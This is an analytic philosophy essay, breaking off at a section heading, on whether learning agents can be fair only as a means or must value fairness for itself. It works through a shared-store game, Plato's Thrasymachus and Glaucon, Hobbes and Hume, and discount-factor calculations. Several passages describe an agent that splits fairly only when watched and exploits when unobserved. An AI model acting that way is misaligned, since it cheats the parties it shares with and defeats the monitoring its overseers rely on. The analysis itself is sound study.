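# Whether fairness can be a mere means for learning agents or must be valued for itself

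## The question, and a case to test it on

A fairness norm is a group's shared rule about how its members divide benefits and burdens. Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether someone who could safely take more than a fair share has good reason not to. Some hold that being fair is in a person's own interest, because people who take too much lose partners and make enemies, and that fairness needs no further reason. Others hold that people have reason to be fair even when they don't benefit from it. The dispute now extends to learning agents, which are systems that change how they choose actions in response to feedback. Some of these agents share resources with people or with each other, and their builders have some influence over why they act fairly.

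In the test case, two agents, A and B, draw on a store that yields 10 units a round, and the fair share is 5 each. Only A can take 8 and leave 2. Doing so is exploiting, which means taking part of another's fair share for one's own gain. If B finds out, the two fight over the store from then on, and each gets 3 units a round.

| What happens in the round | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the fair share | 5 | 5 |
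| A exploits B | 8 | 2 |
| A and B contest the store | 3 | 3 |

Exploiting moves 3 units from B to A without creating any, while the contest destroys 4 units in every round it lasts. A must therefore weigh 3 extra units now against the risk of losing 2 units in each later round. The case does not yet specify how likely B is to find out or how many rounds are left. If B has no chance of finding out, A can exploit safely. This version is the hard one because the reasons for fairness that depend on B's response no longer apply.

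### Three questions in one

"Should A be fair?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

One question is about motive. If A takes 5, what does that choice depend on? A might or might not take 8 if B looked away. The answer is a fact about A, and enough of the right evidence could in principle establish it.

Another question, about justification, is whether A has reason to take 5. Observing A can't settle this, since an agent can be reliably fair for no good reason, or have an excellent reason to be fair and exploit anyway. Calling A's choice "rational" adds confusion because the word has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes cohere from what the agent has reason to do. Its example is a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing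 a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere perfectly. He has reason to press it if reasons come from an agent's strongest desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of his desires. Objectivism about reasons, the view that some facts give an agent reasons to act whatever the agent wants, fits the second account. So "it was rational for A to take 8" may be true in one sense and false in the other.

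The remaining question is what A's designers should build into it. The relevant reasons are the designers', which can differ from A's. A designer might think that A has no reason to be fair beyond the payoffs, but still want an A that never takes 8, because B's owner is a customer. Another might think fairness binds every agent, but rely on monitoring because nobody knows how to make an agent value fairness for itself. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) holds that responsible development depends in large part on whether artificial systems can respond aptly to ethically relevant features at all.

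Two simulation studies illustrate very different design options. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) builds fairness into the agents, which gather berries in a shared world, using ideas from the philosopher John Rawls. Over 2,000 test episodes of at most 50 steps, these agents arrived at more cooperative norms than a baseline society did. Under one such norm, an agent in good health with some berries throws one when its neighbour is doing badly. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) instead changes the agents' surroundings, so that agents treat one another according to reputation. Fair cooperation held up well under a strict norm called stern judging, by which an agent earns a good reputation by helping those with a good one and refusing those with a bad one. Under some other norms, the learning agents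 failed to settle on the strategies that theory predicted, and fairness or cooperation fell. In the store example, the reputation method means that A loses more than B's goodwill by exploiting B, but only if someone finds out.

### Fairness as a means and fairness as an end

Instrumental fairness means keeping to fair shares only because, and as long as, this serves some other goal. Intrinsic fairness means doing so as an end in itself, even when it serves no other goal.

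When B is watching, an instrumentally fair A takes 5 units because it works out that 3 extra units are not worth a contest over the store. An intrinsically fair A also takes 5. Observing a hundred more rounds with B watching would not help tell the two agents apart, because they differ only in what they would do under conditions that have not come up. They act differently only in a round where fairness serves no other end and A knows this. An instrumentally fair A that wrongly suspects B is watching will still take 5, which is one reason why tests of motive are hard to build.

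The same difficulty arises in the older debate about whether people are ever unselfish. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, describes Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. The rescue alone doesn't prove that her motive was unselfish. The risk she took makes a selfish motive seem odd, but someone who thinks all human motives are ultimately selfish can still hold that she was seeking her own benefit, whether or not she knew it.

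A's fairness may be neither instrumental nor intrinsic if A takes 5 only because it can't do otherwise, either because it has never learned how to take 8 or because its program has no such action. Intrinsic fairness also doesn't have to be absolute. An agent can care about fair shares for their own sake and still give them up when enough of the other things it cares about is at stake. So a single act, whether fair or exploitative, doesn't prove whether an agent's fairness is instrumental or intrinsic. It is intrinsic if the agent still gives fairness some weight once it has stopped being useful.

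Some philosophers would call only intrinsic motives "moral". In a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2022), Peter Railton said that moral motivation has to be in a way non-instrumental, and independent of authority or sanction. If A takes 5 because it fears the contest, its motive fails that condition. But this concerns only what to call A's motive and leaves open whether A has reason to acquire a different one.

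### Instrumentalism is not egoism

It is easy to hear "instrumental" as "selfish", and the two do often travel together. Instrumentalism is the view that rationality is choosing good means to one's ends and does not judge the ends themselves. Egoism, in the sense that matters for A's reasons, is the view that one's own good is the only rational final end. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), in its entry on egoism, calls this kind rational egoism, and keeps it apart from psychological egoism, the claim that each person in fact has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare.)

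Suppose that A runs a factory, that the units in the store are tonnes of steel, and that A's only goal is factory output. A's own survival matters to it only so far as it affects output. If the factory would make more goods with a better controller, A would prefer to be scrapped and replaced. An egoist has to call this agent irrational, since its own good (if it has one) plays no part in its choices. An instrumentalist finds nothing wrong with it so long as it picks effective means. A still has a use for B's steel, just as a selfish agent would, because 8 tonnes make more goods than 5. So an agent can threaten other people's fair shares without being selfish. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any final goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence, which leaves room for such agents.

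If A also has equal shares as one of its ends, taking 5 is an effective means to that end, whether or not anyone is watching. Instrumentalism gives no grounds for criticizing this agent either. As Shaver (2011) points out in *The instrumental theory*, someone who accepts an instrumental account of rationality and denies that people are always selfish must allow that a person can act rationally against her own interest. Instrumentalism therefore doesn't settle what A should do with the store until A's ends are specified. It still matters a good deal to the dispute because many people take it to be the whole truth about rational action. Way (2012) notes in *Rationality, instrumental* that if being rational in action is just being instrumentally rational, then it is not always rational to be moral.

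Many people treat the two views as one, and Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, examines the usual argument for doing so. The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the means to its ends but doesn't specify what the ends should be, so on its face it can't require anyone to pursue the greatest satisfaction of their own desires. Defenders reply that this maximum is just the sum of the ends one already has, not an extra end. Korsgaard answers that a maximum doesn't contain its parts in that way, because getting the largest total may require an agent to sacrifice a particular desire, even a strong one. The instrumental principle gives the agent no reason to choose the total over that desire.

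The defender can then say that nobody "really" wants what would spoil their overall happiness. Korsgaard tests this with two examples. Someone who reaches for white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass, but an addict who reaches for heroin does want the heroin. To deny this about the addict, the egoist needs a view about what is worth wanting, which instrumentalism was supposed to do without. Also, if people always wanted whatever served their happiness, they could go against the egoistic principle only through a mistake of fact, so the principle would describe how people work without guiding them. Korsgaard concludes that egoism is a substantive claim about the good and needs its own defence, which instrumentalism can't provide. She doesn't conclude that egoism is false or incoherent.

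Another way to join the views is to define self-interest as getting whatever one prefers. The factory controller and an A whose end is equal shares would then both be egoists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. On this definition he acts from self-interest because he does what he most wants. So does a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade, and the definition gives no way to call one more selfish than the other.

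### Reward, policy and discount factor

So far A could be anyone. If A is a learning agent of the most studied type, its behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent tries actions and feedback makes some of them more likely. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, sets out the standard terms.

After each action, A receives a reward, which is a number. It could be the units A takes, so 5 for a fair round, 8 for exploiting and 3 for a contested round. A's policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation A can be in. For example, A might take 5 units 99% of the time when B is present, and 8 units two-thirds of the time when B is absent. Training adjusts these probabilities, broadly so that actions that lead to more reward become more frequent.

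Actions have later effects as well as immediate ones, so the learning method needs a way to compare reward now with reward to come. The discount factor does this. It is a number from 0 to 1, written γ (gamma), that fixes how much a payoff one round later counts compared with one now. A payoff two rounds later counts γ² as much, and so on. A fair round repeated for ever is therefore worth

5 + 5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = 5 / (1 − γ)

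for any γ below 1. With γ at 0.5 this comes to 10, and with γ at 0.9 to 50. If A exploits once and B finds out, A gets 8 in that round and 3 in every later one, which is worth 8 + 3γ / (1 − γ). That comes to 11 with γ at 0.5 and to 35 with γ at 0.9. The immediate gain is 3 either way, but the later contest costs A only 2 in the first setting and 18 in the second, so exploiting pays at 0.5 even if B is certain to find out, and at 0.9 it doesn't. At γ = 0 the agent is what the textbook calls "myopic": only the present round counts, and 8 beats 5. Between myopia and farsightedness lies a threshold at which exploiting stops paying, and it moves with the chance that B finds out. A high discount factor makes the contest weigh more, but if there is no chance of a contest it has nothing to work on.

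The textbook also advises designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved and leave open how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose games. Under this advice, if A's designers see fair shares as a way of keeping the store productive, they should reward the units and let A discover that fairness helps. If they want fair shares for their own sake, they should include fairness in the reward.

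### Where a disposition comes from and what keeps it going

An agent trained on reward may come to aim at something other than reward, so its training alone doesn't show that it can be fair only as a means to reward. The textbook may suggest otherwise by defining the agent's goal as maximizing total reward, but that definition describes the problem the designers set.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded action. If a robot gets reward for putting away trash, its patterns for spotting trash and picking it up grow stronger, but it need not develop a concern with reward itself. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward in training. The essay's analogy is evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that mostly aim at other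 things.

Suppose that B could see everything throughout A's training, so that exploiting always led to a contest and taking a fair share earned more reward. Training would then favour taking 5, but it could produce either a policy of taking 5 only when B can see or a policy of always taking 5, since both earn exactly the same reward. At an unwatched store, an agent with the first policy would take 8, while an agent with the second would still take 5. Both agents became fair because fairness earned more reward, but only the first agent's fairness still depends on that reward.

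How often training produces one or the other is an empirical question, and specialists disagree about the general point. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. In a later follow-up to the essay, TurnTrout withdrew one of its original arguments, that agents were unlikely to seek reward because they would know nothing about it early in training. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. In symposium slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx traces part of the trouble to expecting reward to be both a simple signal that updates the agent and what the agent tries to achieve.

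The distinction also holds against a familiar debunking argument. In *Why should AI be moral*, a forum discussion, one participant imagines a challenger who tells an AI that its morality was imposed on it solely for its creators' benefit. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether the AI would drop its morality on learning it, which depends on what supports that morality now, or whether the AI would have reason to drop it.

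A disposition's origin and its present support can also differ in a less welcome way. Designers who care about fairness for its own sake may reward A for every equal split, and get an agent that has learned to split equally only when someone is watching. Present support can also change. If A goes on learning after its training, with units taken as its reward, and tries taking 8 from the unwatched store, the reward of 8 will make that action more likely next time. A disposition that is no longer useful can last indefinitely in an agent that has stopped learning, but in one that is still learning it lasts only until the agent tries the alternative, unless something in the agent or its training holds the disposition in place.

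## Plato: Thrasymachus's case for injustice and the replies to it

The best-known ancient case for exploiting comes from Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which Plato's teacher Socrates does most of the talking. The real Thrasymachus taught public speaking, but so little of his thought survives that the argument can only be credited to the character. Anderson (2024) shows in *Just Prospering* that Greek writers had already long disagreed about whether being just makes a person's own life better or worse. "Justice" here means keeping the laws and treating other people with the fairness they deserve, which is broader than fair shares. References such as 338c are to the page and section numbers printed in the margins of most editions.

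### What Thrasymachus claims

Thrasymachus opens by claiming that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger (338c), meaning whoever governs. Democracies make democratic laws and tyrannies make autocratic ones, each for its own benefit, and each punishes those who disobey.

Socrates objects that rulers sometimes misjudge their own interest. If subjects must obey, justice will sometimes require them to do what harms the ruler (339b–e). Cleitophon, another guest, suggests that justice may be whatever the ruler believes is to his advantage, but Thrasymachus rejects this. He replies that a doctor who misjudges a case isn't acting as a doctor when he does so, and that in the same strict sense a ruler never makes mistakes (340d–341a). The figure he admires must therefore be an expert at exploiting people, not someone who succeeds merely by luck or force.

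He then calls justice another person's good and a loss to whoever practises it (343c). He argues that when a business partnership ends, the just partner comes away with less. Of two people with equal estates, the just one pays more tax. A just man in public office neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the state and annoys his friends by refusing them improper favours (343d–e).

Thrasymachus ends his case by praising the tyrant as the happiest of men (344a–c). Burglars and temple-robbers steal piecemeal and face punishment and disgrace when caught, but a tyrant takes everything at once, including the citizens themselves, and people call him blessed. Thrasymachus thinks people condemn injustice because they fear suffering it, not because they object to committing it.

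The tyrant acts from *pleonexia*, a Greek word that roughly means "greed". Rachel Barney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, explains it as the desire to have more than one has, more than one's neighbour has, more than one is entitled to, and in the end everything. Pleonexia leads to exploitation, but an agent can exploit others without it. For example, the factory controller takes B's steel to raise output, with no wish to be ahead of B.

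### Do the claims fit together?

Thrasymachus says that justice is the advantage of the stronger and also that it is another's good, and these accounts don't obviously agree. A ruler acts justly by helping himself on the first account and by helping his subjects on the second. Thrasymachus also calls the tyrant perfectly unjust, although nobody serves the advantage of the stronger better.

Scholars have tried several ways to repair Thrasymachus's position. Kerferd, in *The Doctrine of Thrasymachus in Plato's "Republic"* (1947), tries to show that the doctrine is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)*, Kerferd is among those who treat "another's good" as the central claim and Thrasymachus as an ethical egoist, while others take Thrasymachus to be denying that justice exists at all. Barney reports a proposal to read "the stronger"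 as "whoever is stronger than the agent", so that the formula applies only to subjects. She thinks Thrasymachus takes the ordinary idea of justice for granted and is making two cynical observations about it rather than defining it. The observations are that just behaviour benefits other people at the just person's expense, and that rulers use talk of justice to keep their subjects in line.

Her reading has the advantage of letting the tyrant stay unjust. Roderick Long, in *Thrasymachus and the Relational Conception of Authority*, objects to interpreters who imply that the strong act justly when they exploit the weak, since Thrasymachus explicitly says the opposite. In any case, the claim that injustice pays doesn't depend on settling the definition of justice. Ackah points out that Socrates treats the claim and the definition separately from 347e onwards.

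### What Thrasymachus takes to be rational

Thrasymachus calls justice a noble simplicity and injustice good judgement (348c–d). An instrumentalist could agree only if just people wanted wealth and power and pursued them badly. Thrasymachus sometimes seems to mean this, as if the rulers' talk had fooled just people into working against their own aims. But he never asks what any particular just person wants. According to Barney, he assumes that everyone's advantage is measured by wealth and power, with the pleasures they bring, and that these goods are zero-sum, so one person's gain is another's loss.

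If A's own end were equal shares, Thrasymachus would presumably still call A a simpleton for leaving 3 units in the store. His view is closer to a form of egoism that already specifies what a good life contains than to instrumentalism, though this label is a best guess because Plato doesn't give him a worked-out theory. If it's right, Thrasymachus needs to argue that wealth and power are what is worth wanting, and the only support he offers is the happy tyrant. The zero-sum assumption is also shaky, because although exploiting B is zero-sum, a contest over the store leaves both A and B worse off.

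### The argument from skilled work

Socrates starts from Thrasymachus's own comparison between ruling and skilled work. A doctor, strictly speaking, is someone who heals the sick, whatever fees he collects. Medicine looks after bodies and horsemanship looks after horses, so ruling, strictly speaking, looks after subjects (341c–342e). Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten their sheep for profit. Socrates answers that a shepherd thinking about the sale is practising a second skill, earning money, alongside the care of sheep (345c–346e).

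At most, this shows that caring for something and profiting from it are separate aims. It gives nobody a reason to care without profiting. Socrates more or less grants this when he says that people won't agree to rule without money, honour or a penalty for refusing, and that the best of them rule to avoid the penalty of being governed by someone worse (347a–c). If A manages the store well for B only because someone pays it to, A's care for B is still instrumental.

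He also uses the comparison against pleonexia. A musician tuning a lyre doesn't try to outdo other musicians, since they all want the same correct tuning, whereas an unmusical person would try to outdo everyone. The just person doesn't try to outdo other just people and so resembles the expert, while the unjust person resembles the ignoramus (349b–350c). Barney finds the last steps questionable and the talk of "outdoing" confusing, but she thinks the argument raises an important point, that the goods skills produce aren't zero-sum. One patient's recovery, for example, doesn't make anyone else ill. So Thrasymachus is wrong if he thinks everything worth having is like money. The argument doesn't help with things that are like money, since a store of 10 units doesn't grow when A stops trying to outdo B.

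### The gang of thieves

Socrates next asks whether a city, an army or a gang of thieves could get anything done if its members wronged one another (351c). Thrasymachus agrees that they couldn't. Injustice causes hatred and faction, so any gang that has carried out a robbery must have had some justice in it, and its members were only half corrupted (352c). People who were unjust to everyone couldn't act together at all.

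This is the best reply in Book I, and it damages Thrasymachus's ideal. His tyrant can't enslave a city alone, so he has to keep at least some of his promises to his guards. The "complete" injustice that Thrasymachus praises is probably impossible for anyone who needs accomplices.

But the argument supports fairness only inside the gang. Suppose A and B are partners who raid a store belonging to C. Each has reason to split the loot fairly, because a partner who feels cheated may not come on the next raid. This gives neither of them a reason to leave C's store alone, and dealing fairly with each other makes them better at robbing it. Their reason to be fair to each other is instrumental, and it disappears when the partnership ends.

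The argument is even weaker against secret cheating. Anderson makes this point about a similar argument in an anonymous defence of justice from the fifth century BC, which held that people can't survive outside lawful groups. A group may need justice without each member having to be just or benefiting from it, because some unjust acts are too small or too well hidden to disturb the group. Similarly, a thief who can skim from the loot unseen loses nothing as long as the gang holds together.

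Socrates tries to close the gap by applying the argument to a single person. If injustice sets the members of a gang against each other, he says, it must also set an individual against himself and leave him unable to act (351e–352a). He has not yet given a reason to think so, and someone can cheat a stranger without feeling any inner conflict.

### The function of the soul

In the final argument of Book I, Socrates says that pruning-knives, eyes and ears each have a function, which is the work they do better than anything else. Each does its work well only if it has its proper excellence. The soul's function is to manage, deliberate and live, and its excellence is justice. So the just person lives well and is therefore happy, and injustice is never more advantageous than justice (352d–354a).

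The argument depends mostly on two steps. The first is the claim that justice is the soul's excellence, which comes from the argument about musicians, and Thrasymachus had told Socrates that he didn't accept that argument's conclusion. The second is a shift in the meaning of "living well", from carrying out the activities of life competently to having a life that is good for the person living it. A tyrant who deliberates and governs with great skill seems to live well in the first sense, but Socrates and Thrasymachus disagree about whether he does in the second. Socrates himself isn't satisfied, and ends by admitting that he doesn't yet know what justice is, so he can hardly know whether it makes anyone happy (354a–c).

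### Glaucon's stronger version

In Book II of the *Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon. Glaucon says he doesn't believe the case for injustice, but he offers to restate it so that Socrates can answer it properly.

Glaucon begins by sorting goods into three kinds (357b–358a). People want harmless pleasures for their own sake, and they want health and sight both for their own sake and for what follows from them. They put up with exercise and medical treatment only for the results. Socrates places justice with health, but Glaucon says most people place it with medical treatment. In the terms used for A, they think there is reason to have only instrumental fairness.

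On their account, justice began as a compromise (358e–359b). It is best to wrong others without being punished, and worst to be wronged without being able to take revenge. Since suffering wrong is worse than doing it is good, people who can't do wrong without also suffering it agree to prohibit it. Anyone strong enough to wrong others safely would be mad to join the agreement. Hobbes later built a theory of political authority on a similar bargain.

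To show that people keep to the compromise unwillingly, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave the same way (359d–360d).

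The ring creates the same situation as the unwatched store, but with a kingdom to gain instead of 3 units. Glaucon predicts that everyone who had the ring would give in to temptation, and he calls this a great proof that nobody is just willingly, but he has no evidence for the prediction beyond its plausibility. Even if he is right, some of those people might have cared about justice for its own sake and cared about a kingdom more. Their giving in also wouldn't show that they had good reason to. For that, Glaucon relies on a further claim, that if someone left the ring unused, others would think him a fool, even though they would praise him in front of one another.

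Glaucon then compares a just man with an unjust one (360e–362c). As long as a just man has a good name, nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the honours. So Glaucon gives his just man a lifelong reputation for the worst injustice, and the man ends up whipped, racked, blinded and crucified. The unjust man can talk or force his way out of any slip and has a perfect reputation for justice, which brings him offices, marriages and profits. Socrates has to show that the just man is happier.

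The store gives a milder version. If A is fair but B wrongly suspects it, A gets 5 units once and 3 in every contested round after that. If A exploits B but has a good reputation, it gets 8 every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fair life is worth 32 units and the exploiting life 80. Socrates must find something in the fair life worth more than the 48-unit difference.

This test is harder than the question requires, because someone could value fairness for itself, at 3 units or much more, without thinking it outweighs torture. But Socrates accepts Glaucon's terms.

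### Whom does justice serve?

Glaucon says he is renewing Thrasymachus's argument, yet he seems to contradict it. Thrasymachus holds that justice serves the strong, while Glaucon describes it as a treaty among people too weak to do without one. Chung (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Solution to the Inconsistency between Thrasymachus and Glaucon*, models the treaty as a game and shows that the two accounts can be reconciled.

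Two people meet where there is no law. If both act justly, each gets 0. Someone who wrongs a just person gains x, and the victim loses z, where z is larger than x because suffering wrong is worse than doing it is good. If both try to wrong each other, person 1 succeeds with probability p, which stands for his strength, and otherwise becomes the victim. His expected payoff is then px − (1 − p)z, and person 2's is (1 − p)x − pz. Both do better under a truce only if both of these numbers are below zero, which happens when

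x / (x + z) < p < z / (x + z).

Chung does not give x and z specific values. If x = 3 and z = 6, for example, p must lie between one third and two thirds.

| Person 1's chance of winning | Person 1 gets, if both attack | Person 2 gets, if both attack | Who gains from a truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | both |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −4.2 | person 2 only |
| 1 (person 1 has the ring) | 3 | −6 | person 2 only |

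In the first row, the two people are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. A treaty would therefore benefit both, provided something enforces it. In the other rows, the stronger person gains nothing from a treaty.

One of Chung's solutions is a democracy of the weak. People who would lose to a strong man one at a time first band together. He can then fight the whole group and lose, or fight others as strong as himself, which also leaves him worse off on average. He now expects a net loss if he stays outside the group, so he joins. The weak govern this society, which makes them "the stronger" in Thrasymachus's political sense, and justice is to their advantage.

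The other solution is a dictatorship. People can specialize and produce a surplus, C, only under law. The strong man proposes how to divide it. The weak man will accept a share of 0, because he would face a loss without law. The strong man therefore takes all of C, as long as it is more than he could get by fighting. If p is 0.8 and C is 10, he gets 10 instead of 1.2, and the weak man gets 0 instead of −4.2. Both gain, so Glaucon is right that people accept justice for its results. The ruler gains more, as Thrasymachus said he would.

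The second solution achieves its reconciliation only by taking "justice" to mean obeying the law of one's society, and Chung accepts that the terms are unfair. Mutual advantage was supposed to explain fair shares, but it can equally well support a split in which one side gets everything and the other gets nothing. Neither solution deals with the ring. The democracy depends on the assumption that four or five armed people can overpower any single opponent, which fails if they can't see him. The dictatorship model stipulates that anyone who enters society makes no further attacks, so it leaves out people who join and then cheat in secret.

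### Plato's answer: order in the soul

Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that defenders of justice have only ever praised its rewards, and that nobody has explained what it does inside the soul, where neither gods nor people can see it. Socrates answers him in *Republic*, Book IV (443b–445a). By then he has divided the soul into reason, a spirited part that loves winning, and an appetitive part that wants pleasure and the money to pay for it. A person is just when each part does its own work and reason rules. Socrates describes injustice as a civil war among the parts and compares it to disease in the body.

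This supplies the step missing from the thieves argument, and it explains why the ring doesn't help. The ring hides its wearer from other people, but the harm Plato describes is to the wearer's own soul. Unjust acts make a soul more unjust, just as unhealthy habits damage a body, whether or not anybody is watching. Plato thinks the tyrant is worse off even though he has gained a kingdom, because his soul is ruined.

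Thrasymachus's expert ruler is a hard case for Plato's claim that unjust people are at war with themselves, because he looks calm and disciplined and takes exactly as much as he can get away with. Plato has to reply that the ruler's reason serves his greed or ambition instead of governing them, and Barney notes that Plato takes injustice to consist in this subjection. The reply works only if reason has ends of its own. An instrumentalist, who denies this, will see nothing out of order in the ruler. The reply also requires that people with well-ordered souls leave other people's property alone, and that inner order is worth more than everything the exploiter gains, even to a man on the rack.

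If all of that is true of human beings, Plato has given them a reason to be fair when nobody is looking. He calls an action just when it preserves or helps to produce the right order in the agent's soul (443e). That order is an end in itself, and the fair act is partly a means to it. This reason doesn't depend on B's loss. Anderson observes that Greek writers generally wanted to know whether justice benefits the just person, whereas most philosophers now think people have just as much reason to do the right thing when it is against their interests.

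The argument also doesn't carry over easily to an agent built differently. The factory controller has one goal, with no appetites or pride competing with it, so taking 8 tonnes of steel disturbs nothing inside it. If it is still learning, the extra reward will change it by making it more likely to exploit again. Plato would call that change a disease, but he would first have to show that such an agent has a healthy state and that fairness is part of it.

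## Fairness as a bargain, from Hobbes to Gauthier

Plato based the reason to be fair on the proper order of the soul. Anyone who doubts that souls have one can look instead to what people gain by keeping their agreements. If that gain is reason enough, an agent can have reason to be fair because of the ends it already has, and even the factory controller could have reason to leave B its steel. Glaucon described justice as a treaty of this sort, though he didn't believe the account himself and wanted Socrates to answer it. On that account, anyone strong enough to break the treaty safely would be mad to keep it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that breaking such an agreement is unreasonable even when it happens to succeed.

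### Hobbes and the Foole

For Hobbes, injustice is breaking a covenant, which is roughly an agreement that leaves at least one side to do its part later. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he adds that a covenant of mutual trust doesn't bind while either side has reason to fear the other will break it. Justice therefore begins only when a government can threaten a punishment that outweighs the benefit of breaking a covenant.

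Hobbes then brings in an objector, the "Foole". The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust. But he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after their own preservation and contentment. This is in effect the question raised by the ring of Gyges, but his best case involves no magic. It is a breach so profitable that it puts the breaker beyond other people's power, such as an heir killing the king to get the crown.

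Hobbes replies first that an act should be judged by what the agent could foresee. Someone who does something that tends to destroy him hasn't acted wisely just because an accident saves him. Hobbes then argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. A group would admit or keep him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on such mistakes. An attempt to seize a crown will probably fail, and if it succeeds, it teaches others to do the same.

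This works well against a Foole who announces his policy or has to cheat openly, but less well against one who cheats in secret. Hobbes has to answer that the secret cheat can't count on staying hidden. That is often true, but at the unwatched store A knows that B can't see. Hobbes can then argue only that losing one's allies is so disastrous that even a small chance of it outweighs the gain.

Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't make anyone what Hobbes calls a just man. Such a man takes all the care he can to act justly and scorns to owe his contentment to fraud, a motive Hobbes thinks rare. Someone who refrains from wrongdoing out of fear is still unrighteous, because the apparent benefit of his actions shapes his will. By this standard, an A that takes 5 units to avoid a contest acts guiltlessly but isn't just.

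### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume, in the Conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes an opponent who avoids the Foole's mistake. Hume thinks virtue generally serves a person's own interest, but he allows that justice may be an exception. No society could last without respect for property, but a single theft doesn't destroy society. A "sensible knave" may therefore follow the general rule that honesty is the best policy while taking advantage of every exception. He doesn't reject the treaty and is glad that other people keep it.

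Hume admits that if the knave thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. Someone who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and Hume expects him to act accordingly. Hume thinks honest people have peace of mind, can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, and often see knaves ruin themselves. The knave means to cheat moderately and secretly, but he gives in to a tempting chance and loses everyone's trust for good. Even a knave who is never caught has given up a character he could live with in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

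The warning about temptation gives the knave a reason he can accept, since it concerns his own prospects. But it relies on human weakness, so a knave with better self-control can ignore it. The appeal to peace of mind works only on people who would feel bad about cheating. Hume seems to know this, since he offers it as a description of honest people, not as a proof that would convert anyone.

### When fairness pays

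We can use the store to test Hobbes's appeal to risk. A compares taking 5 every round with taking 8 every round until B finds out, after which the two contest the store forever. Let d be the discount factor (the textbook's γ), and let p be the chance in each round that B discovers A taking 8.

The fair plan is worth F = 5/(1 − d). A contest that goes on for ever is worth 3/(1 − d) from the round it begins. Call the value of the exploiting plan E. A gets 8 now. By the next round, there is a chance p that the contest has begun and a chance 1 − p that A is back where it started, with a plan still worth E. So

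E = 8 + d × [p × 3/(1 − d) + (1 − p) × E].

Collecting the terms in E gives

E = [8 + 3dp/(1 − d)] / (1 − d + dp).

Fairness pays at least as well when F ≥ E. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d)(1 − d + dp) turns this into

5(1 − d) + 5dp ≥ 8(1 − d) + 3dp,

which simplifies to 2dp ≥ 3(1 − d), or

p ≥ 1.5(1 − d)/d.

The 3 is what A gains by exploiting for one round, and the 2 is what it loses in every round of the contest. At d = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.17. The fair plan is worth 50, while exploiting is worth about 56 if B has a one in ten chance of noticing and about 45 if the chance is one in four. At d = 0.6, the threshold is 1, so the fair plan only matches exploiting if B is certain to notice. When d is below 0.6, exploiting is worth more even if B is certain to notice.

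The threshold also depends on how badly A does in the contest. If A gets c units a round in the contest instead of 3, and c is below 5, the condition becomes p ≥ 3(1 − d)/[(5 − c)d].

| Discount factor | Lowest p if A gets 0 in the contest | Lowest p if A gets 3 | Lowest p if A gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 100% | none is enough |
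| 0.5 | 60% | none is enough | none is enough |

The column for 0 is closest to Hobbes's account, in which a covenant-breaker loses everything. A patient agent there should refrain from exploiting even when discovery is very unlikely, so this column is the most favorable case for his reply. But if A is strong enough to get 5 or more from an open contest, discovery leaves it no worse off than fairness would, and exploiting beats fairness at every d below 1.

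The calculation's assumption that the contest never ends favours fairness. At d = 0.9, a contest lasting a single round reduces A's payoff by only 1.8 in present value, so A would exploit even if B were certain to notice. The calculation also assumes that B will fight. B has reason to, because it gets 3 from the contest and 2 from submitting to exploitation. If A were stronger and the contest left B with only 1, B would do better to submit, and A could ignore the threat.

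Hume's knave can decide case by case whether to cheat, and he does so only when the chance of discovery is low enough. Any purely instrumental reason to be fair allows this policy, as long as the agent can tell the safe occasions from the dangerous ones.

### Many bargains are stable

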